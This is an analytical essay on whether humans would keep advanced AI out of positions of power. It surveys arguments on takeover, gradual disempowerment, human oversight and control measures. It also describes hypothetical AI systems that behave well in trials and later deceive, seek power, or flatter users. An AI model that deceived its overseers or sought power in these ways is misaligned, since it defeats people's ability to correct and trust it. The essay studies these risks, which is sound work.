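# Would humans withhold positions of power from advanced AI, and what would it cost?

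## What it means to withhold power from an AI

Withholding power from an AI means deliberately keeping it out of positions of power that it could fill. A position of power is a role whose holder can make consequential decisions for other people, such as running a company, commanding military forces, judging cases or governing. The idea matters because the best-known arguments about the dangers of AI concern misaligned AI, which pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system without any power can do only limited harm, so a sceptic can accept that companies will build such systems and still doubt the danger, arguing that nobody would put them in charge of anything.

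### Where the step sits in the argument

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives one of the fuller statements of this doubt ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace reduces the usual case to three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be very bad by human standards; and systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating resources over time. The doubt about power concerns the third claim.

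Grace compares two people to show where human power comes from. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average gifts in modern America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built, and his share of them depends on having a job, a wage, citizenship or even the presidency. An AI that drew its power from the same society would likewise depend on what that society let it do, which might be rather little. Grace pictures superhuman systems that don't own property, vote or earn money, while the proceeds of their work go to human owners. Employers would have a motive to keep things that way, because even a well-behaved system is a risky hire if they cannot check what it values.

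Grace does not rely heavily on this argument. In the same essay, Grace allows that such systems might take power in the long run if they grow more capable and nothing else changes, and describes a constant risk that persuasive systems will talk people into handing power over. On this account, withholding power slows the danger but does not remove it. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

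The other standard treatment is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its argument has six premises: that capable, planning AI becomes feasible by 2070; that people have strong reasons to build it; that safe versions are much harder to make than versions that merely look attractive; that some of the systems people deploy then seek power in harmful ways; that humanity loses control for good as a result; and that this would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability that all six hold at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. Carlsmith devotes a section to the sceptic's objection that nobody would deploy an AI that is going to seek power, just as people would stop flying if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up.

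Carlsmith's answer is that the worrying AI systems would be useful and would behave well in tests. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for vaccine designs, cancer cures and military plans. The chimpanzees hold no office, but their influence grows with each request. When a pandemic starts, people want the vaccine, and a candidate who refuses the chimpanzees' campaign advice loses a senate race to one who takes it. The analogy doesn't measure anything, and Carlsmith concedes that drug companies compete to be first without an obvious collapse in safety. But it does show how AI systems could gain influence without anyone appointing them to office.

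Carlsmith counts an AI system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory for a position of real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. An AI that only gives advice is therefore already deployed. The suspicious society that Grace describes could keep AI out of every office and still have deployed many AI systems in this sense, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

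### Five rungs and a hospital budget

Authority comes in degrees. For example, in a hospital that spends £300 million a year, a finance director now manages the money under a board. An AI could take part in that work at any of five levels of authority.

1. Adviser. The AI studies the accounts and recommends moving £2 million from agency staffing to the emergency department. The finance director reads the recommendation and does as she likes with it.
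2. Executor whose every act a person approves. The AI drafts the transfers, contracts and purchase orders, and no money moves until someone has signed for each one. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop.
3. Supervised agent. The AI moves money by itself, up to £50,000 at a time. Staff watch the log, and they can reverse a payment or switch the system off.
4. Independent decision-maker. The AI sets the budget, and its allocation stands without anyone's consent. The board can replace it at the end of the year but cannot reopen the decision to close a ward.
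5. Holder of power that nobody can take back. The AI sets this year's budget and every later one, and the board has no means of removing it.

The first three roles are subordinate because a human keeps the right to decide, overrule and dismiss. The supervised agent fits this description less well, since it acts before anyone has checked, but the staff can still undo what it does. The independent decision-maker is the first role that counts as a position of power. Many people hold such positions, including judges, who can rule without the approval of whoever appointed them. So a society that withholds power from AI may still use it heavily, and may let it pay thousands of invoices a day, provided that it gives AI no role beyond the supervised agent.

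An AI that makes decisions independently can become irremovable without a law or a vote. Suppose the hospital lets its accountants go, and after six years nobody on the staff can rebuild the budget by hand. The board still has the right to dismiss the system, but doing so would stop the payroll. The ladder ranks formal authority, the recognised right to decide, which can differ from real authority, the effective control over what happens.

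### Capability, task and office

"Limiting AI" can mean limiting what a system is able to do, which tasks it performs without a person, or which positions of power it holds. This report uses "withholding power" only for the third.

A limit on capability restricts what the system is able to do. Carlsmith's example is an AI skilled at one kind of scientific research but poor at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. It looks much less dangerous than a generalist and about as useful for curing cancer. A limit on tasks doesn't change the system's skills but determines when a person must be present. The hospital's AI may pay the electricity bill unattended, for example, but not a redundancy settlement. A limit on offices determines whose decision is final.

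These do not always occur together in practice. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed, as a case of software doing harm before a human supervisor could react. The trading programs were narrow and held no office, but they did their one task very fast and on their own. Conversely, if a statute makes a funding formula binding on every hospital in a region, the formula has the standing of an independent decision-maker, even though a schoolchild could do the arithmetic. Carlsmith's chimpanzees have enormous capability but no office while they stay in the laboratory.

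AIs that are given only small tasks can still end up doing the work of a position of power together. Carlsmith sketches a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system generates plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another breaks the chosen plan into jobs. Together, these narrow systems do the firm's strategic planning. A person could take over one of the tasks as a check, although Carlsmith expects pressure to remove slow humans from the chain as the systems improve.

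The limits also depend on one another, which makes the sceptic's position weaker than it looks. Human societies manage people with imperfect motives by controlling their options. A firm might hire Bob as a contractor and pay him without giving him access to its bank account. Carlsmith takes this as a model for handling AI, but points out that if Bob is good enough at hacking, he can get into the account anyway, and the firm may not find out. A less capable system also has more reason to cooperate and settle for the power people offer it. Refusing an office therefore protects best against systems that are not very dangerous in the first place, unless security and monitoring improve as fast as the systems do. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy AI might help security and monitoring keep up.

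### Power over people and power to act

Part of the dispute arises because people shift between different senses of "power". In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes two. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to act is the ability to take a broad range of actions.

Power over others need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides who trains, how, and in which position, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always has a loser because it requires someone to be dominated. Power to act, by contrast, can increase for several people at once. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and able to do many more things, and the patients who recover can do more too.

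This matters for the standard argument because it expects AI to seek power to act, such as money, computing resources, technology and whatever else helps with almost any goal. Humans do not necessarily lose anything when an AI gains that kind of power. Bales holds that the quick inference from AI empowerment to human disempowerment depends on conflating the two meanings of power. In the hospital, an AI adviser that finds £10 million of waste increases what the hospital can do without taking anything from the board, whereas an AI that can close a ward has power over the people in it. Bales discusses a view on which this ability can amount to domination even if the AI never uses it, so long as it could act without regard to those people's interests.

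Offices consist largely of power over others, where one side's gain can be the other's loss. Withholding them is aimed at that kind of power and leaves AI free to gain a great deal of power to act. But an AI with wide power to act may acquire scarce things, such as land or money, that people then go without, or it may use its abilities to get power over people after all. Bales distinguishes domination from two further losses: incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its say in the course of civilisation. One can occur without the other. For example, people might keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, leaving humanity with almost no influence on the course of civilisation.

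How bad things get depends heavily on the scope of an AI's goals. A trading system meant to make as much money as possible, forever, could use all of the world's resources, while one that only has to judge within the next minute whether a single trade is wise would have little use for them. Bales ends by listing ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment relies on, though Bales does not treat every one as necessary. One is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. If people refused, the case would be weaker, but a sufficiently capable system might still take power without being given it.

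### Butler, Turing and the first proposals

People worried about machines taking control before computers existed. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872, thirteen years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a traveller finds a country that has scrapped its modern machinery because a professor argued that machines were evolving and would one day supplant humanity (the chapters on machines are online as *The Book of Machines Chapter 8*). The professor rejects the idea that machines will only ever serve, arguing that the servant becomes the master by steps too small to notice and that people already could not live without their machines. Alan Turing returned to the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would soon outstrip human powers, since machines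 would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that at some stage people should expect machines to take control as in Butler's novel. This remark moves directly from superior ability to control, without mentioning any human decision to grant or withhold power.

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed dozens of proposed responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of domains. They grouped the proposals by whether they change society, constrain the AI from outside or shape its internal design. Relinquishment, the Erewhonian remedy, gives up the technology altogether, while confinement lets the system exist but restricts its contact with the world. The survey lists confinement among the most promising measures for the medium term, along with regulation and "oracle AI", a system built only to answer questions, which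 would sit on the adviser's rung. It does not include relinquishment in that list. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe how a subordinate role might not last. AGIs start as "subservient tools", people come to rely on them and hand them more and more decisions, and replacing them gets harder even if they stop being subservient. AGIs could climb the whole ladder this way without anyone choosing to put them on the top rung.

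### Two separate questions

Whether humans will withhold power from advanced AI is a separate question from whether they should. Answering the first means predicting what firms, armies, courts and voters will do. The second calls for a judgement about costs and dangers, and AI executives were disputing it in public in November 2026. Someone may expect a handover, the transfer of decision-making power over society from humans to AI, and dread it, or may expect societies to refuse and think they would be wasting what AI could have done for them. Carlsmith expects that at least some people will press ahead too fast, but does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build. He thinks sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right course, provided that people choose it on purpose and understand what they are choosing.

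## The view that humans will keep AI in subordinate roles

The fullest case that people will keep AI subordinate is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They call this their median outcome but give no probability. Their forecast is also partly a recommendation, so some of their confidence depends on people following their advice.

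### Keeping capable systems from becoming powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps: more capable AI gains more power, and powerful AI then escapes human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so people can intervene at either step. People who worry about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power. They therefore work on alignment, getting a powerful system to act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

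They use "power" to mean the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to what Bales calls power to act. Like Grace, they think this power comes from knowledge and tools. They count AI as one of those tools, so they think better AI makes people more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with its help.

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that this is true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in its user. Its example is chess. Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997 and then argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. The human partner has added nothing since around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the chess example but attribute it to speed, and they think few real tasks resemble chess. If they are wrong about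 that, many human supervisors will only make the result worse when they overrule the machine.

### What would hold AI back

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new systems have to prove themselves on small jobs before anyone gives them large ones, and they regard such trials as a fundamental part of how organisations adopt technology. They apply this argument to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. A system that took its orders so literally, they argue, would fail early and visibly, long before it had any say over consequential decisions. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

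This is a good argument about crude failures, but people also use trials to decide which systems get more authority. In the hospital from the previous section, an AI that pays invoices for two years without a mistake has earned a higher spending limit, and later perhaps control of the budget. Trials therefore keep only unreliable systems in subordinate roles, and humans would need another way to keep reliable ones there.

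Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason AI stays under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it drew on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think the case helps explain why complex models spread slowly where safety is at stake. But trials are meant to keep faulty tools from reaching patients, and this one passed its tests and was used in hospitals.

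A firm that can push the cost of accidents onto other people will skimp on safety, and customers often can't tell. Regulation is meant to make the firm bear that cost, through liability, inspections and compulsory labelling. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has worked in several older industries and is working for self-driving cars, but they admit that it has not worked for social media, where platforms raced to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still dispute what harm a feed does. Liability would also restrain AI least in the positions of power where restraint matters most, such as running a company or a ministry, because the effects take years to appear and people argue about the causes.

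Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does it, just as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide knowledge work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the executing stage, but they think that better AI alone won't compress the other two.

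Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, said that writing and debugging code made up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work even before AI. Engineers still have to find out what customers need and understand the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan compares them to crane operators, who let the machine do the lifting but stay in control of it.

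### Control without approving everything

Narayanan and Kapoor reject having a person approve each thing an AI does (a "human in the loop") as a general answer, because it throws away most of the benefit of automation. Either the approver ends up approving actions without really checking them, or a competitor with a less safe system wins the business. They place this arrangement at one extreme of oversight and leaving all safety decisions to the AI at the other.

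In between they list many methods, mostly borrowed from other kinds of engineering. In the hospital, auditors could test the AI before it starts work and again every quarter. Monitoring software could alert a person to unusual payments. A circuit breaker could halt all payments once the day's total passes £500,000. Under the rule of least privilege, from computer security, the AI would have access only to the supplier accounts it needs. The bank could keep each payment reversible for a day. A simpler, more dependable program could check the AI's proposals, and the AI could learn to refer a decision to a person when it is unsure.

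A hospital that did all this would have a supervised agent, the third rung of the ladder, and nobody would have to sign thousands of invoices. Narayanan and Kapoor's version of subordination therefore allows AI to do a great deal of work unattended. They even object to laws that divide decisions only into fully automated ones and all others. Such laws put the same burden on a firm with good monitoring as on a firm with none, which discourages firms from developing better oversight. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

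That may be right for payments. It is harder to believe about decisions made in high office, because many of them can't be undone. The hospital can reverse a payment the next morning, but it can't easily reopen a ward after the nurses have found other jobs.

### Armies, temptation and deception

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern, but they leave it out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics, and they think it needs a deeper treatment than they could give. This is a large omission for the question of whether people will withhold power from AI, since commanding forces is among the clearest positions of power, and generals don't answer to customers or insurers. A country could keep AI out of every boardroom and still put it in charge of weapons, and the essay gives no reason to doubt that.

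Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end will be an "ever-present temptation", because it removes the delays of having people specify and check the work. They reply that such automation makes the work harder to follow and control, and that the added risk will discourage people from giving up too much control. This works if the people who are tempted also bear the losses from an accident, but their own case for regulation begins with firms that don't. The danger also has to become apparent in time, because a company that has cut supervision and then had three good years will probably conclude that the supervision was a waste of money.

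By 2026 Narayanan was putting more weight on politics. In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said it would be "already dystopian" for AI to own and run companies and to hire and fire people, even if the AI were aligned, because this would damage human dignity and democratic government. Avoiding that future would take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. This is a weaker claim than the prediction that withholding will happen largely by itself. People might have good reasons to refuse AI such roles and still fail to organise the refusal.

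The most serious objection to trials in minor tasks is that a system may behave well only until people trust it. Suppose an organisation tries out 100 systems, of which 80 are sound, 15 careless and 5 deceptive. The careless ones make a visible mistake in one task out of fifty, and the deceptive ones make none while they are on trial. After 200 small tasks, a careless system has about a 2% chance of a clean record, so the trial eliminates almost all 15. All 5 deceptive systems remain, and their share has risen from 5% to nearly 6%. More small tasks would not expose them, because the trial detects only carelessness.

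Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat deception as an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. Developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to catch deceptive AI. Secure infrastructure and financial controls would also make it harder for a deceptive system to cause serious harm.

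These measures are sensible, but the argument has changed. In the paperclip example, ordinary business habits removed bad systems without anyone needing to understand how they worked. Against a deceptive system, safety depends on detection keeping up with deception, and on the other defences holding if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that defenders have the advantage, but their position now relies on uncertain technical progress, and it was appealing because it seemed not to require that.

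### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. This matters for power because a leader who keeps overruling a much better forecaster will keep making worse decisions. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about that, there is much less reason to share Grace's worry about systems that talk people into handing over power.

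The main evidence on forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

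AI caught up a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

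How much this shows is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' side, points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The institute adjusts for this gap statistically and acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found another weakness, which is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on the platform questions, so a system could score fairly well by copying that price. None of the 527 entrants up to August beat the market price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

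Human professionals have stayed ahead of AI for longer at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In the four quarters up to mid-2025 covered by *AI forecasting in 2026*, teams of professionals outscored teams of the best bots every time, by about 11 points in the first quarter and 20 in the last. The gap was narrowing by July 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated a score of about 31 for the best AI systems and 36 for the top professionals, and predicted parity in about six months.

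So the prediction still narrowly holds, because AI has matched humans on the main benchmark but not clearly surpassed them. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the limit on accuracy can shift as data improve, and that trained teams with fairly simple tools can come close to it. If so, AI scores should soon level off at most slightly above the human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says the answer should be clear within a year or two. But parity already matters, because an organisation that can get an expert panel's accuracy from software has less reason to keep the panel, even if the software never improves.

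### Adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would continue to spread slowly in highly consequential tasks. They had examined about 50 uses of software to predict what would happen to individuals, such as whether someone would commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

Medicine fitted the prediction well, at least up to 2025. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, though that included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The magazine Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet it had 55% more radiologists than nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer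 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about reliability. Narayanan told the Seoul conference that his team had tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, but nearly useless for unattended work if any task might fail at random. The team also measured whether agents could cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell that they had failed, and whether people could recover from the failure. Narayanan concluded that an agent could not yet be general-purpose, automated and used for high-stakes work all at once.

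Some people who expect much faster progress agreed in part. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* jointly with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They expected AI to remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029, though strong general AI might change that.

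But adoption has not been slow everywhere. Narayanan acknowledges that programmers took up coding agents particularly fast. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, accepted that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In another post that month they noted that slow adoption does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or bank to reorganise. They had also admitted in their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

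Slow adoption would only delay the decision about whether to give AI authority. Narayanan expects the barriers to AI's economic use to fall over a couple of decades, and hopes that reliability will keep improving. If organisations withhold authority because AI makes too many mistakes, that reason weakens as AI makes fewer. They would then need another reason, such as Narayanan's objection that AI should not run companies however well it does the job. Voters and governments would have to enforce that objection, because markets don't.

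## The view that humans will hand power over without being forced

Many people will have their own reasons to put AI in high office, even if voters and governments want to keep it out. Kaj Sotala, co-author of the survey of proposals described earlier, lists five such reasons in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018): economic gain or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. Any of these could lead someone to deliberately free an AI from its restrictions, or even to put it in charge of a large company.

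### Five reasons to let an AI loose

Companies already accept large risks from software for profit. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million, yet financial firms kept trusting automated trading with enormous sums. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, infers that some companies will risk a disastrous malfunction if the possible profit is large enough. Startups have less to lose than established companies, so they have a reason to give AI more freedom than those companies dare to. Armies face similar pressure because they need to act quickly. The operators of some missile-defence systems have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan.

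Criminals and terrorists may not care whom an AI system harms. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, would have been very unlikely to confine a dangerous AI to protect the public.

Other people might free an AI out of conscience. Some philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and Sotala imagines a designer who comes to see an AI as something like a child that deserves to act for itself. The designer might feel this way even knowing that nothing in the system corresponds to suffering.

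People may also hand power to an AI because they are confident that it is safe. AI researchers in 2016 did not confine their systems, many of which were directly connected to the internet, because they reasonably thought the systems were nowhere near general intelligence. A later team could make the same judgement about a system that was much closer, or could wrongly believe that it had given its system human values.

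Sotala gives desperation as one reason someone might free a dangerous AI, and borrows an example from the economist James Miller in which a person who is dying or losing a war does so for a small chance of survival. A patient with a 1% chance of living through the year might think a freed AI would raise it to 10%. Freeing it would then make sense to the patient if they cared mainly about surviving, whatever it did to everyone else.

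Sotala argues that blocking one of these routes is not enough. If 200 organisations each had a 1% chance of freeing a dangerous system in a given year, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did. But a freed AI would still be far from governing anything. Crime, conscience and desperation explain why people might free a few systems, but a suspicious society of the kind Grace describes could still refuse to let those systems own or earn anything. For AI to run thousands of ordinary companies and ministries, a great many people would have to choose it, and only profit and confidence seem common enough motives for that.

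In Sotala's "gradual takeover" scenario, the profit motive is enough to make companies, governments and individuals depend on AI step by step, as in the earlier survey. They know this is risky, but it makes money and the AI is very good at giving people what they like. Sotala adds that an AI might never need to hold office if nobody dared to refuse its advice.

### Institutions that no longer need people

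Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how people could lose their influence through a process like this without anyone seizing power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people because they need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, and think people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

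In the economy, companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century workers have received about 60% of GDP for their labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the rest to people. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, wages will no longer be households' main source of income, and companies will have less reason to make what households want.

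Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, which they call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but lose their say over what the economy is for, and most activity eventually goes into things like building computers for AI. In the more extreme one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

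States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need helped to make states more responsive to their citizens. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, have less reason to listen to citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Taxes on AI companies could put every government in that position. Suppose taxes on wages supply £600 billion of a government's £1,000 billion revenue. A general strike then threatens most of the budget. If automation cuts that £600 billion to £50 billion, the government can outlast almost any strike. Even dictators have had to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, and an automated army would remove that worry.

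Oil is an imperfect comparison. Norway grew rich on it and remained a democracy, though it already had strong institutions before it found oil. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial and puts more weight on people's ability to stop work or rebel.

The argument about culture is harder to test. Ideas used to spread only through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI writes, selects and reads much of what circulates, ideas could spread without benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Accounts of Sydney by users and newspapers entered the training data of later models,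 and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduced it easily.

Healthy institutions may not be able to rescue failing ones. If people lose their wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Voters would then have to defend their income through a political system in which they were already losing influence.

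### How a firm loses the ability to run itself

A company could hand power to AI without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose a wholesaler supplies food to 3,000 restaurants and schools. In the first year, the head of purchasing lets an AI choose suppliers, and costs fall by 2%. The AI switches suppliers several times a day, too often for the sales staff to keep prices in line with costs, so in the second year the sales director lets another AI set prices. In the third year, the finance director lets AI decide which customers get credit, since that depends on prices and deliveries that AI already controls. The personnel manager stops hiring trainee buyers because there will be no jobs for them.

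By the sixth year, the last experienced buyers have retired. The chief executive asks why the firm has stopped supplying schools. It stopped because of thousands of connected decisions about prices, credit and delivery routes, which only the AI can explain. The board still has the right to switch everything off, but rebuilding the old departments would take two years, and the customers would not wait that long.

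Each manager compared AI with the people doing one job and was right that AI did it better. The firm lost its ability to work without AI, and that loss didn't appear in any manager's budget. The systems did what the managers asked throughout. Mowshowitz stresses that gradual disempowerment requires no misaligned AI, no disobedience and no collusion between systems. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) similarly argues that in private life, people hand over more and more decisions as AI improves, until deciding for themselves only makes things worse.

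A more far-sighted chief executive might have kept the human departments. But if that made the firm's costs 4% higher and its profit had been 3% of sales, it would have started to lose money. Kulveit and colleagues expect many firms to face this choice. They add that employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but have few such obligations when they use AI.

The idea that competition leads to delegation is older than their paper, which cites several versions of it. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressures tend to favour selfish species, probably including future AI systems, and that this could end in human extinction. In the same year, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. The wholesaler's human buyers would also be at a disadvantage here, because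 a supplier whose AI can close a deal in seconds has little reason to wait a day for a reply. Critch and Russell imagine such companies eventually forming a closed "production web" that needs neither human workers nor human customers. Critch later gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal estimate, and much higher than most people would give.

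Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to preserve human control instead, but that protection weakens as AI makes fewer errors. If the wholesaler pays supervisors £2 million a year and they prevent £5 million of errors, it will keep them. Once the AI improves and they prevent only £1 million of errors, the wholesaler will save money by letting them go.

### Owners and voters keep their rights

Companies would still have shareholders, and citizens would still have votes. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition from cheap copies might drive those wages down to subsistence, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a small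 group of people. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also need a state willing to enforce them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let AI systems act without direction, because those who insist on directing them will fall behind.

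The British monarchy shows that a formal right can outlast the power that went with it. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he does not decide how much. But the monarchy is a poor example of losing power unnoticed, because Parliament won control of taxation partly through a civil war and the execution of Charles I.

Davidson's objection is convincing about the few people who control the leading companies and governments, since it is hard to see how they would all lose power if their AI served them well. But it gives everyone else little reassurance. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on AI that replaces labour, concludes that such AI would weaken society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already have power. People with no shares or bargaining power would lose their influence whether AI or billionaires gained it.

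### Aligned AI could warn people

Davidson argues that if alignment works, the presidents and chief executives who control AI can ask truthful, superintelligent assistants whether they are about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so they have a good chance of making agreements that last. Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that was more competent and better motivated than people.

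Kulveit and colleagues similarly recommend AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But an aligned AI serves whoever it works for. The wholesaler's pricing system did what the sales director wanted, and nobody had asked any of the systems to preserve the firm's ability to manage without them. Someone would have to want that ability preserved and have the authority to insist on it.

People would also have to want the truth. Trying to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of other firms selling products built on their models. In this scenario, customers choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so sellers supply those, and people who prefer honest assistants become a shrinking minority.

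Some evidence suggests that people have such tastes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. For example, some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm.

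The share of such conversations in the feedback data also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only be because different people were giving feedback. The problems were most common in personal matters such as relationships. So the study supports the claim that some people like to defer to AI, but provides little evidence about whether a board or a parliament would.

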